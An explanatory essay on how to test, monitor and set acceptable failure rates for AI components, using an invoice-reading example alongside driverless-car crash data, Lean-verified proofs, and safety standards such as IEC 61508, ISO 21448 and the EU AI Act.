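Testers rarely know nothing about a system before they start. Bayesian statistics allows them to begin with a belief about the failure rate and revise it after each result. The simplest starting point is to treat every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. As Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, explain, the estimated failure rate after t clean tests is then

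1 / (t + 2)

If all failure rates are assumed equally likely before testing, a component that passes 298 tests in a row has an estimated failure rate of 1 in 300. Under the same assumption, it has only about an even chance of passing the next 298 tests without a failure.

Haensel and colleagues apply the formula separately to each kind of input and weight the results by how common each kind is. They developed the method for driverless cars that move to a new city, where the mix of driving situations changes. For the invoice company, suppose 95 percent of invoices are typed and 5 percent are handwritten. If it spends all of its 300 tests on typed pages and finds no errors, the estimate is

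0.95 / 302 + 0.05 / 2 = 2.8 percent

Nearly all of this comes from the untested handwritten pages. If the company had used 20 of the tests on handwritten pages and again found no errors, the estimate would have been 0.6 percent.

The method is useful for deciding what to test next, but its estimates depend on how people divide the inputs. If the company treats all invoices as one kind, 300 clean tests give an estimate of 0.3 percent. If it distinguishes 30 equally common layouts and tests each 10 times, 300 clean tests give an estimate of 8.3 percent.

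Testers can also start with evidence about the particular system, such as its development under a strict standard or the record of similar products. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a cautious method that requires only a few beliefs and makes the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with them. Say the company wants to show that a new reader's error rate is below 0.1 percent, and past experience has already made it 90 percent confident that the rate is at most 0.01 percent. The pessimistic assumption is that a good reader has a rate of exactly 0.01 percent and a bad one only just misses the 0.1 percent limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n independent clean tests,

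confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The company's confidence reaches 95 percent after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 under the rule for clean tests. Here the 95 percent is an actual probability that the claim is true, given the company's beliefs. If the company had started only 50 percent confident, it would have needed 3,270 tests. It needs fewer because earlier evidence made it 90 percent confident at the start, so the conclusion is only as good as the reasons for that 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence can justify claims of lower failure rates, but not rates as low as aircraft require.

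Salako and Zhao found that a long enough run of successes eventually lowers assessors' confidence in a system if they doubt that its results are independent and start with too little confidence in it. For example, a reader with an error rate of 0.01 percent and independent results has a 37 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests without an error. A reader with an error rate of 10 percent, whose results in any one run are either all right or all wrong, has a 90 percent chance. A longer clean run is stronger evidence for the worse reader, because the first reader's chance falls with each added test while the second's stays at 90 percent.

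In some cases a few failures would have given the assessors more confidence than none, because isolated failures show that the tests do not all pass or fail together. The company can also reduce the doubt by drawing the invoices from many suppliers, scanners and days instead of taking all 10,000 from the same batch.

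## How quality assurance and system design change

The invoice company is responsible for the tax function and the reader from when it writes their requirements until it stops using them. Both go through the same stages, but most stages involve different work for each.

| Stage | Tax function | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The right tax for every amount and date | A maximum failure rate for each kind of invoice and each level of harm |
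| Release test | Every test case passes | The upper limit on the failure rate is below the maximum |
| Regression test | Whatever worked before still works | The new version removes more errors than it adds, and adds no serious ones |
| Error report | A developer finds the faulty line | A developer finds out whether the error is part of a pattern |
| After release | Developers respond to reports | Clerks also check a sample every day |
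| Retirement | Nobody needs the function any more | The reader no longer meets its maximum, or nobody can show that it does |

### Requirements for each kind of case

An invoice reader could meet a single requirement of 99 percent accuracy and still misread every invoice from a small supplier. For safety-critical systems, the National Academies describe an alternative called scenario-driven development. Engineers first divide everything the system will have to handle into a catalogue of scenarios, including deliberate attacks. For a driverless car, one scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain, with parked vehicles nearby. The engineers then set a target error rate for each scenario, lower where mistakes would do more harm, and collect the training data needed to reach it.

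The invoice company might write these requirements:

| Kind of invoice | Any misreading | Amount at least ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | At most 0.6% | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Handwritten | At most 8% | At most 1 in 100,000 |

When 95 percent of invoices are typed, a reader that exactly met the limits in the first column would have an overall error rate of 0.97 percent. The present reader misreads 0.5 percent of typed invoices and 10.5 percent of handwritten ones. Its overall error rate is about the same, but it fails the requirement for handwritten invoices.

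The requirements also have to cover the training examples, which the National Academies treat as the component's specification. Engineers decide how many they need from a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves as examples are added. Suppose the handwriting reader learned from 2,500 pages and has a 10.5 percent error rate, of which 0.5 points are unavoidable and the rest halves whenever the number of pages quadruples. Reducing the error rate to 8 percent would take about 4,400 pages in total, and at 500 handwritten invoices a day the company could collect the additional pages in four days. Reducing it to 2 percent would take about 111,000 pages, or seven more months of collecting, and the company might prefer to have clerks enter the handwritten amounts instead. The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as this kind of trade-off between the cost of data, the errors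 that remain and the cost of dealing with them elsewhere in the system.

They also want a separate team to specify and collect the test data. A team that had clerks reread the pages would have noticed that the export script was turning 1.750,00 into 1.75.

The National Academies recommend that each learned component have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, because a catalogue cannot list situations nobody has thought of. They acknowledge that training such a detector is paradoxical, since engineers with examples of a new kind of input will usually want to train the component itself on them. Testing the detector also requires assuming that future surprises will resemble known ones, which nobody can check before release. The proposal is therefore better at controlling known weaknesses than at finding unknown ones.

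### Release and regression tests

One failed test case is enough to stop the release of a new tax function. The AI invoice reader passes if, for each kind of invoice, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is below the maximum allowed. A random test of 5,000 invoices contains only about 250 handwritten ones, so the company may have to collect more handwritten invoices.

The test team should also check whether the component relies on accidental patterns in its training data. The National Academies suggest altering something irrelevant, such as the background of a picture, and seeing whether the output changes. If the component reads invoices, a tester could replace the letterhead on 500 of them and compare the amounts it extracts before and after. The tester doesn't need to know the correct amounts, because the test only checks whether the output stays the same.

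When developers change the tax function, they run all the old tests again, and any case that used to pass and now fails is a regression. Retraining the reader will almost always cause some regressions, so the company has to count them. Suppose it runs the old and new versions on the same 5,000 invoices:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 4,930 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 |

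Errors have fallen from 50 to 40. In daily use, the new version correctly reads about 60 invoices that the old one would have misread, but misreads about 40 that the old one would have read correctly. Those 40 may include invoices from suppliers who never had a problem before.

McNemar's test compares the two versions using only the 50 invoices on which one was right and the other wrong, because the other 4,950 do not help to decide which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 50 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about one time in five. This is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. If the new version had instead corrected 12 errors and added 2, the total would also have fallen from 50 to 40, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time.

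Someone should also look at each newly misread page. If the new version read amounts on several of them as ten times too high, the company should keep the old version, even though the new one makes fewer errors.

### What to do with one reported error

A developer who receives an error report about the tax function looks for the faulty line, but if the report is about the AI document reader, she first has to find out whether the misread page is one of the expected errors or a sign of a recurring problem.

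She could start by checking 20 more invoices from the same supplier. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of three or more misreadings is about 1 in 1,000, so if she finds three, she has good reason to suspect the layout. But if she did this for all of the day's hundred misreadings, she would find three or more by chance about once every ten days. So she should confirm the pattern on a second set of invoices before anyone spends money on it.

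If she finds a pattern, the company can retrain the invoice reader with more examples, write a rule for that layout, or send that supplier's invoices to a clerk. If she finds none, she records the error without changing the invoice reader.

A failure may also come from how components interact. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of an assistant for maintenance workers. It retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each part may seem to have worked when examined alone. Pan and colleagues therefore ask engineers to look for failures at four levels: a single component, the loop in which an agent chooses and checks its actions, the agent's compliance with its permissions, and the network of agents and people around it.

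### Control charts and error budgets

After release, the company has to notice when the error rate changes. Suppose clerks check 500 random amounts a day. At an error rate of 1 percent, they find 5 errors on average. Shewhart's control charts usually have limits three standard deviations from the average, which gives an upper limit of

5 + 3 × √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 11.7

If the clerks find 12 or more errors in a day, someone looks for a cause. Chance alone would produce such a day about twice a year. If the true error rate jumped to 3 percent, the clerks would have about a four in five chance of finding that many on the first day. A rise to 1.5 percent would take them about 13 days on average to detect, and the reader would make some 650 extra errors in that time. Charts that add up small deviations over several days detect a slow drift sooner. Pan and colleagues advise choosing between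 such methods by comparing the cost of a false alarm with that of a late one.

An error budget converts the maximum failure rate into the amount of failure a company allows over a set period. Google's engineers popularised the idea for online services. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, the service may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that time is used up, the developers stop releasing new features and work on reliability.

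If the invoice company allows an error rate of 1.2 percent, its error budget is 3,600 misreadings a month. The invoice reader normally makes 3,000, which leaves 600 for experiments and accidents. A new version that misreads 3 percent of a day's invoices makes 200 more errors than usual that day, so three such days use up the remaining 600. The company then releases no new versions until the next month.

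With 500 checks a day, the company's estimate of the month's misreadings is uncertain by about 480 in either direction, nearly as much as its remaining margin of 600. It also needs a separate limit for serious errors, since avoiding a hundred small misreadings does not make up for one overpayment of 50,000 euros.

### Logs that record exposure

Calculating a failure rate requires a record of failures and of how much the system was used, a quantity reliability engineers call exposure. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from four companies that tested driverless cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The reports count disengagements, the times a car left its self-driving mode.

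| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, and Zoox's rate was seven times higher than Waymo's. Cruise's rate fell by about 7 percent a month and Pony AI's by about 14 percent. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2 percent a month, but its monthly counts varied more than expected under the simplest statistical model. After correcting for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's decline from no change. In such cases they advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress. Disengagement counts also exclude dangerous behaviour in which nobody took over.

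For an AI agent, exposure could be the number of tool calls or the hours spent on tasks. Pan and colleagues want each log entry to record the task, its exposure, the exact version of the system, the information and tools it used, the permissions someone checked, any human intervention, the severity of a failure and the repair that followed. Engineers can then treat retraining as a repair and compare failure rates before and after it. The company needs to log how many invoices of each kind its invoice reader read, as well as the ones it misread.

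### Evidence that expires

Test results apply only to the version of the system tested. Pan and colleagues therefore say that evidence expires when the model, the stored documents or the tools change. Even a new prompt may invalidate earlier results, so they ask engineers to document every change and retest whatever it affects.

Suppose the reader is a language model, and somebody adds a sentence to its prompt telling it to ignore late-payment fees. The company has to run the whole comparison again, because nobody can tell from the sentence which results it could affect. With the tax function, a developer can often tell from the code which results a change could affect.

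The same rule can also lead the company to retire the invoice reader. If the model's vendor withdraws the old version, the company has to test the replacement as a new component, even if it is better on average. Or most suppliers might start sending electronic invoices with the amount in a data field. The remaining scanned pages would probably be harder to read on the whole, and the old failure rate would no longer apply to them.

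Pan and colleagues build their programme from methods that reliability engineers already use, but they have few field records for testing it on AI agents. Collections of AI incidents rarely record exposure, and recent studies of agents mostly use simulated tasks. Pan and colleagues accept that controls on an agent's memory and actions are sensible engineering, but that no one has yet measured how they affect failure rates in the field.

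### Tests that stay the same

Most of the code around the reader needs the same tests as any other program. The export script must turn 1.750,00 into 1750 every time, and the validation check must stop every negative amount. Developers can also write pass-or-fail tests for whether the reader returns a number rather than text, answers within two seconds, rejects damaged files and keeps one customer's pages hidden from another.

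*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on long experience with critical systems such as flight control. It treats basic quality procedures and exact version records as the minimum for trusting any system. Without those records, nobody knows which version of the system the test results apply to.

With a frozen reader, the company can also run the same 100 pages after every update to the server. If any amount differs from the last run, something has changed, though the new amount isn't necessarily wrong.

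### Making the system safer than the reader

A misread invoice does harm only if the company acts on it. Designers can therefore make the whole system more dependable than its learned part. Kästner's *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train's doors, where a camera with a learned component looks for passengers in the doorway and a pressure sensor stops the door if it meets resistance. A passenger in the way gets trapped only if the camera system misses them and the sensor also fails, or if an operator has switched off both. Although the designers cannot make the camera system perfect, they can add a second sensor and make the door stay open when the sensor's software crashes.

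The invoice company can set similar limits with a few lines of ordinary code. Suppose 70 percent of invoices have a purchase order, and the system stops any payment that differs from it. If misreadings are spread evenly, the rule catches about 70 of the day's 100. It will also stop some correct amounts, for example after a price rise, which someone then has to deal with. For invoices without a purchase order, the company can require a clerk's approval for any payment above a fixed sum. This is a better way to prevent tenfold overpayments than trying to prove by testing that the reader almost never causes one.

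The invoice reader can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. The National Academies compare this with a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead and slows down until its cameras have a better view. The equivalent for an invoice is to scan it again or request a clean copy. Declining works only if the reader's confidence is lower on the pages it misreads than on the ones it reads correctly.

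Some mistakes do little harm if people can undo them. If the company tells a supplier the amount three days before paying, the supplier can point out a shortfall, though few suppliers will complain about being paid too much. Kästner's train company can repair a damaged carriage, but some harm, such as a passenger's death, is irreversible.

Finally, the system needs a fallback for when the reader breaks down or the control chart shows a problem. Kästner describes a train that loses one of its sensors and continues more slowly, keeping farther from obstacles. The invoice company could go back to the previous version of the reader, or pay only the invoices that match a purchase order and postpone the rest.

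### How well people catch rare errors

The most familiar safeguard is a person who checks the output. If clerks review all 10,000 invoices and catch 80 percent of the errors, then

100 × (1 − 0.80) = 20 errors remain

and accuracy rises to 99.8 percent. At 20 seconds a page, the review takes about 56 hours of work a day, or seven full-time clerks. If the clerks also wrongly change 1 in 1,000 correct amounts, they add about 10 errors, and the total is 30.

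People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search crowded pictures for tools, a task similar to luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 picture in 100 did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later examined the same images in a set where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

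Clerks who look for misreadings on 1 percent of invoices are in a similar position, so 80 percent may be optimistic. *Planning for Mistakes* adds that people who receive too many prompts start dismissing them unread.

A company can get more from its reviewers by showing them fewer pages that are more likely to contain errors. Suppose the AI reader's 300 least confident answers include 70 of the day's 100 errors. If the clerks check only those pages and miss 12 percent of the errors, about 8 remain, along with the 30 on pages that nobody checked. By reading 3 percent of the pages, the clerks would leave 38 errors, compared with 30 if they had reviewed every page and missed 30 percent of the errors.

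The clerks could also type the amounts on those 300 pages without seeing the reader's answers, and a program could compare the two sets of amounts. The clerks would then no longer be searching for a rare mistake. For any other kind of review, the company can plant known errors among the real pages and measure what share of them reviewers catch, much as airport scanners show staff images of weapons that are not in the luggage.

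### Why two 99 percent components do not make 99.99 percent

Suppose the company buys a second reader, also 99 percent accurate, and sends every page on which the two disagree to a clerk. As with the two filters against attacks, both readers would be wrong on only 1 page in 10,000, or one page a day, if their errors were independent. If the clerk always settled the disagreements correctly, the system would be at least 99.99 percent accurate.

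In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption of independence on conventional programs. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. The individual versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers had made similar mistakes in handling the harder ones.

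Learned components have more reasons to fail together, because developers often train them on the same data. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying the failure rates of such agents.

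The two invoice readers each misread 100 pages a day. Suppose 40 of those pages are the same, and the readers return the same wrong amount on 60 percent of them. Then 24 errors pass the comparison unnoticed, compared with at most one if their errors were independent. The system's accuracy is 99.76 percent, which is still a real improvement and requires the clerk to look at only 136 pages. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly have little doubt that using different versions of a component makes critical systems more reliable, but they say it is very hard to show by how much.

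A second component helps most when it uses different information. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends combining cameras with radar and thermal sensors, because conditions that make one fail may not affect the others. Both invoice readers process the same coffee-stained invoice, but the purchase order has no stain, so comparing a reader's amount with the order is likely to catch more errors than comparing the two readers' amounts.

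### A checker that makes the failure rate irrelevant

A component that fails very often can still produce results that are certain to be correct, if those results can be checked conclusively. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer, even if the person who found them made a thousand wrong guesses first.

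*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because there are so many steps, a computer usually does the checking. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects each step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says the work took months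 of repeated attempts under expert guidance.

Lean checked every step of the proof and would have rejected it if any step were invalid, so nobody has to know how often Claude went wrong while producing the proof to know that it is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code within a day, and several independent checkers had accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists separate checks of the code, its assumptions and the statement it proves. One independent kernel, nanoda, checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. A shorter, rewritten version of 76,000 lines then passed six different kernels.

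A fairly accurate checker would not have been enough, for the same reason that most of the fraud detector's alarms were false. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries, and a checker accepts every correct attempt. If the checker also accepts 1 percent of the wrong attempts, 91 percent of the attempts it accepts are wrong. If it accepts one wrong attempt in a million, that share falls to 0.1 percent. An exact checker accepts no wrong attempts, so the model's failure rate affects only how long the search takes and how much it costs.

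### What an exact checker needs

People first have to state exactly what counts as a right answer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version about all natural numbers fails when a, b and c are all zero. Lean checks a proof of the statement as written, even if the writer meant a different one.

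Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Some statements also depend on thousands of lines of definitions that somebody must read. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it carefully. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement.

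The checker also has to be correct. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug. For them this was a conventional defect, which they could fix by repairing a faulty piece of code.

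The case also revived the argument about redundancy. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialising in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, but as with the 27 missile programs, its failures may not be independent of the first's, especially if someone is looking for a proof that will fool both.

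Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes creating con-leche, a kernel that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) cautions that the software used to build and run con-leche could still contain bugs. The developers therefore added a translation of con-leche into another programming language, where the same bug is very unlikely.

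Most tasks lack a program that can always confirm whether an answer is correct, because nobody can define exactly what makes, for example, a summary good or a diagnosis right. Other tasks, such as reading invoices, have a clear goal, but a program that could always check the answer would already be able to do the task perfectly.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a thoroughly tested checking program where a result is hard to produce but simpler to check. Many tasks have parts like this. If the invoice reader also extracts the items and the tax, a few lines of code can test whether they add up to the amount payable. A reader that returned the subtotal of 1,250 instead of the total of 1,500 would fail this test, because the items and the tax come to 1,500. The test would miss cases where the reader misread an item and the total in matching ways, or where the supplier added up wrongly.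 If it catches 60 of the day's 100 misreadings, the company still needs a failure rate for the other 40.

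## What failure rate is acceptable, and who decides

Some misreadings will get past every check the invoice company adds, and someone has to decide how many are too many. Safety engineers call this limit the tolerable risk. The National Academies define it as the level of risk that society accepts in a given context, where risk depends on how often harm happens and how severe it is. An air force may accept more risk from an aircraft than an airline would, and the Wright brothers accepted more than today's passengers do. According to the National Academies, engineers, companies, regulators and the public need to discuss where to set the limit. If it is too high, people get hurt, and if it is too low, it can hold back a useful technology.

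### Four yardsticks

The company could compare the invoice reader's 1 percent error rate with a fixed limit of 1.2 percent, which the reader meets. Fixed targets work best when several suppliers build parts of one system, because each supplier needs to know in advance how good its part must be. The main objection is that the limit may be arbitrary. Nothing about invoices makes 1.2 percent the right number, and a manager could have chosen it because the reader would pass.

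The company could also use the human error rate as its standard. If clerks who type the amounts get 0.5 percent wrong, the automated reader is worse than the people it replaces. This comparison makes most sense when a machine takes over work from people, since a lower error rate then means fewer errors for the same amount of work. But an experienced clerk and a tired temporary worker have different error rates, and a machine may make mistakes that neither of them would.

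The failure rate can also be compared with that of the best available alternative. Electronic invoices with the amount in a data field would prevent nearly all misreadings, so both the reader and the clerks do badly by comparison. This is a strong argument when the safer option is ready and affordable. However, small suppliers may be unable to send electronic invoices. The best alternative also keeps changing, so a good reader would become unacceptable as soon as a competitor released a better one.

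Finally, the company could weigh expected harm against benefit. Suppose typing an invoice by hand costs 50 cents and the clerks' mistakes cost another 10 cents on average. The reader costs 1 cent to run, but its mistakes, including rare large overpayments, cost 70 cents per invoice, so the clerks are the better choice. If a clerk has to approve every large payment, the overpayments stop and the expected harm falls to 20 cents. The reader is then much cheaper, though it still misreads 1 percent of invoices. This yardstick is the most complete of the four, but it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, such as the company's savings on wages and a supplier's loss when it is paid 250 euros too little.

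### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation.

The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even a scratch, while people leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided that this was certainly or possibly so for 22 percent of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles:

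Waymo: 1.28 crashes per million miles

human drivers: 4.06 crashes per million miles

Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. The evidence on rarer events is weak. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could be anywhere from 62 percent lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. None of Waymo's crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash on average over the same distance, and none about a third of the time.

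Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries. Its cars were still in about 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Its own rate of 0.67 is 90 percent below its benchmark but only 47 percent below Teoh's. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because it counts every injury crash that Waymo reported but only the human crashes that people reported to the police.

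People also disagree about which human drivers to compare a driverless car with. Teoh and colleagues note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". Readers of alyssavance's blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) had the same dispute. One wanted to compare driverless cars with a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that the average matters, which for a driverless taxi means the average taxi driver. The average is the right comparison for the total number of crashes, because the machine replaces whoever would otherwise have driven. But a careful driver who rides in a driverless car instead of driving her own may gain much less safety than the average suggests.

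To weigh harm against benefit, we also need to know how far the cars travel. Teoh and colleagues warn that driverless taxis could cancel their benefit by adding traffic. At a crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, total crashes would rise only if more than three driverless miles replaced each mile of human driving.

### Why people may reject a machine that errs less often

In a 2019 survey in China by Peng Liu and colleagues, people wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Whether Waymo meets this demand depends on which crashes people count. Its overall crash rate is about a third of the human rate in the IIHS study, and its serious-injury crash rate is about one-nineteenth of the human rate in Waymo's own figures.

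People may also object to the kind of mistake. US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how Waymo's cars would stop for such a bus and then drive on before it had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reports that Waymo updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked.

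Such mistakes are worth worrying about even when the average is good. A car that fails in a situation most drivers find easy may have other weaknesses that nobody has thought to test. The whole fleet also runs the same software, so a flaw can affect every car, whereas one person's bad habit affects only the car they drive. And the new risk falls on children getting off a bus, who did not choose to ride in a driverless taxi.

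Another reader of alyssavance's post suggested that everyday tasks have developed around the mistakes people make. On roads, for example, drivers and pedestrians know roughly what a distracted driver might do and can allow for it, but they have less experience with a machine's mistakes. Waymo's mix of crashes is also different. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but almost half of Waymo's. In the earlier data from Teoh and colleagues, the other car usually ran into Waymo's.

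Waymo still had to deal with particular failures despite its good average. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school. The child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. When Waymo recalled cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA.

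These failures justify repairs and restrictions on where the cars may drive. They are a weaker argument for banning the cars, because present figures suggest that human drivers would have injured several times as many people over the same miles.

### Numerical targets in safety standards

IEC 61508 divides safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for the electronic flight controls of an aircraft. For each level, the standard gives one range of dangerous failure for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions in frequent or constant use.

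| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A shutdown system that works 99 percent of the times it is needed is at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If a plant needs it once a year, it will fail about once a century. The same percentage is far worse in constant use, where the invoice reader makes about four errors an hour, 400,000 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1.

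This comparison shows only the scale, because the reader is not a safety function and its accuracy counts harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. The standard also requires strict methods to prevent design mistakes, so meeting the numbers would not be enough.

Aviation authorities limit the probability of a failure according to its severity. US and European guidance for large aircraft sets the limit at about one in a billion per flight hour for failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe, and one in 10 million for the next level of severity. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

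The European guidance explains where the billion comes from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these accidents resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

The target therefore began as a comparison with past accidents, and it applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

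According to the National Academies, someone who flew every day at the 2022 risk level for commercial jets would be in a fatal accident after about 25,000 years on average. If each flight were only 99 percent safe, the average would be 100 days.

### What the standards ask of learned components

Older safety standards deal mainly with systems that break down or contain design mistakes. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers a car that works as designed but meets a situation it cannot handle. For example, it applies when a camera fails to recognise a snow-covered road sign, even if no developer can find a bug.

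Under the standard, developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. They then have to make the known hazardous situations safer and search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances. Before release, they must show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they have justified. Developers largely choose what to base these criteria on, such as the accident record of human drivers.

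ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI in safety functions and contains no binding requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply the existing safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for this.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

According to the report, the evidence required also depends on how the system uses the AI. A component that decides when to stop a machine needs stronger evidence than one that cannot affect the safety function. For many learned components, the practical advice is to add a conventional component that supervises them or takes over when they fail.

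ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. Developers following it must derive the learned component's safety requirements from those for the whole car, treat the training and test data as part of the safety work, and keep monitoring the component after release. They must also combine the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the three documents sets a general accuracy figure, so a developer cannot cite 99 percent, for example, as the accepted standard.

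### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

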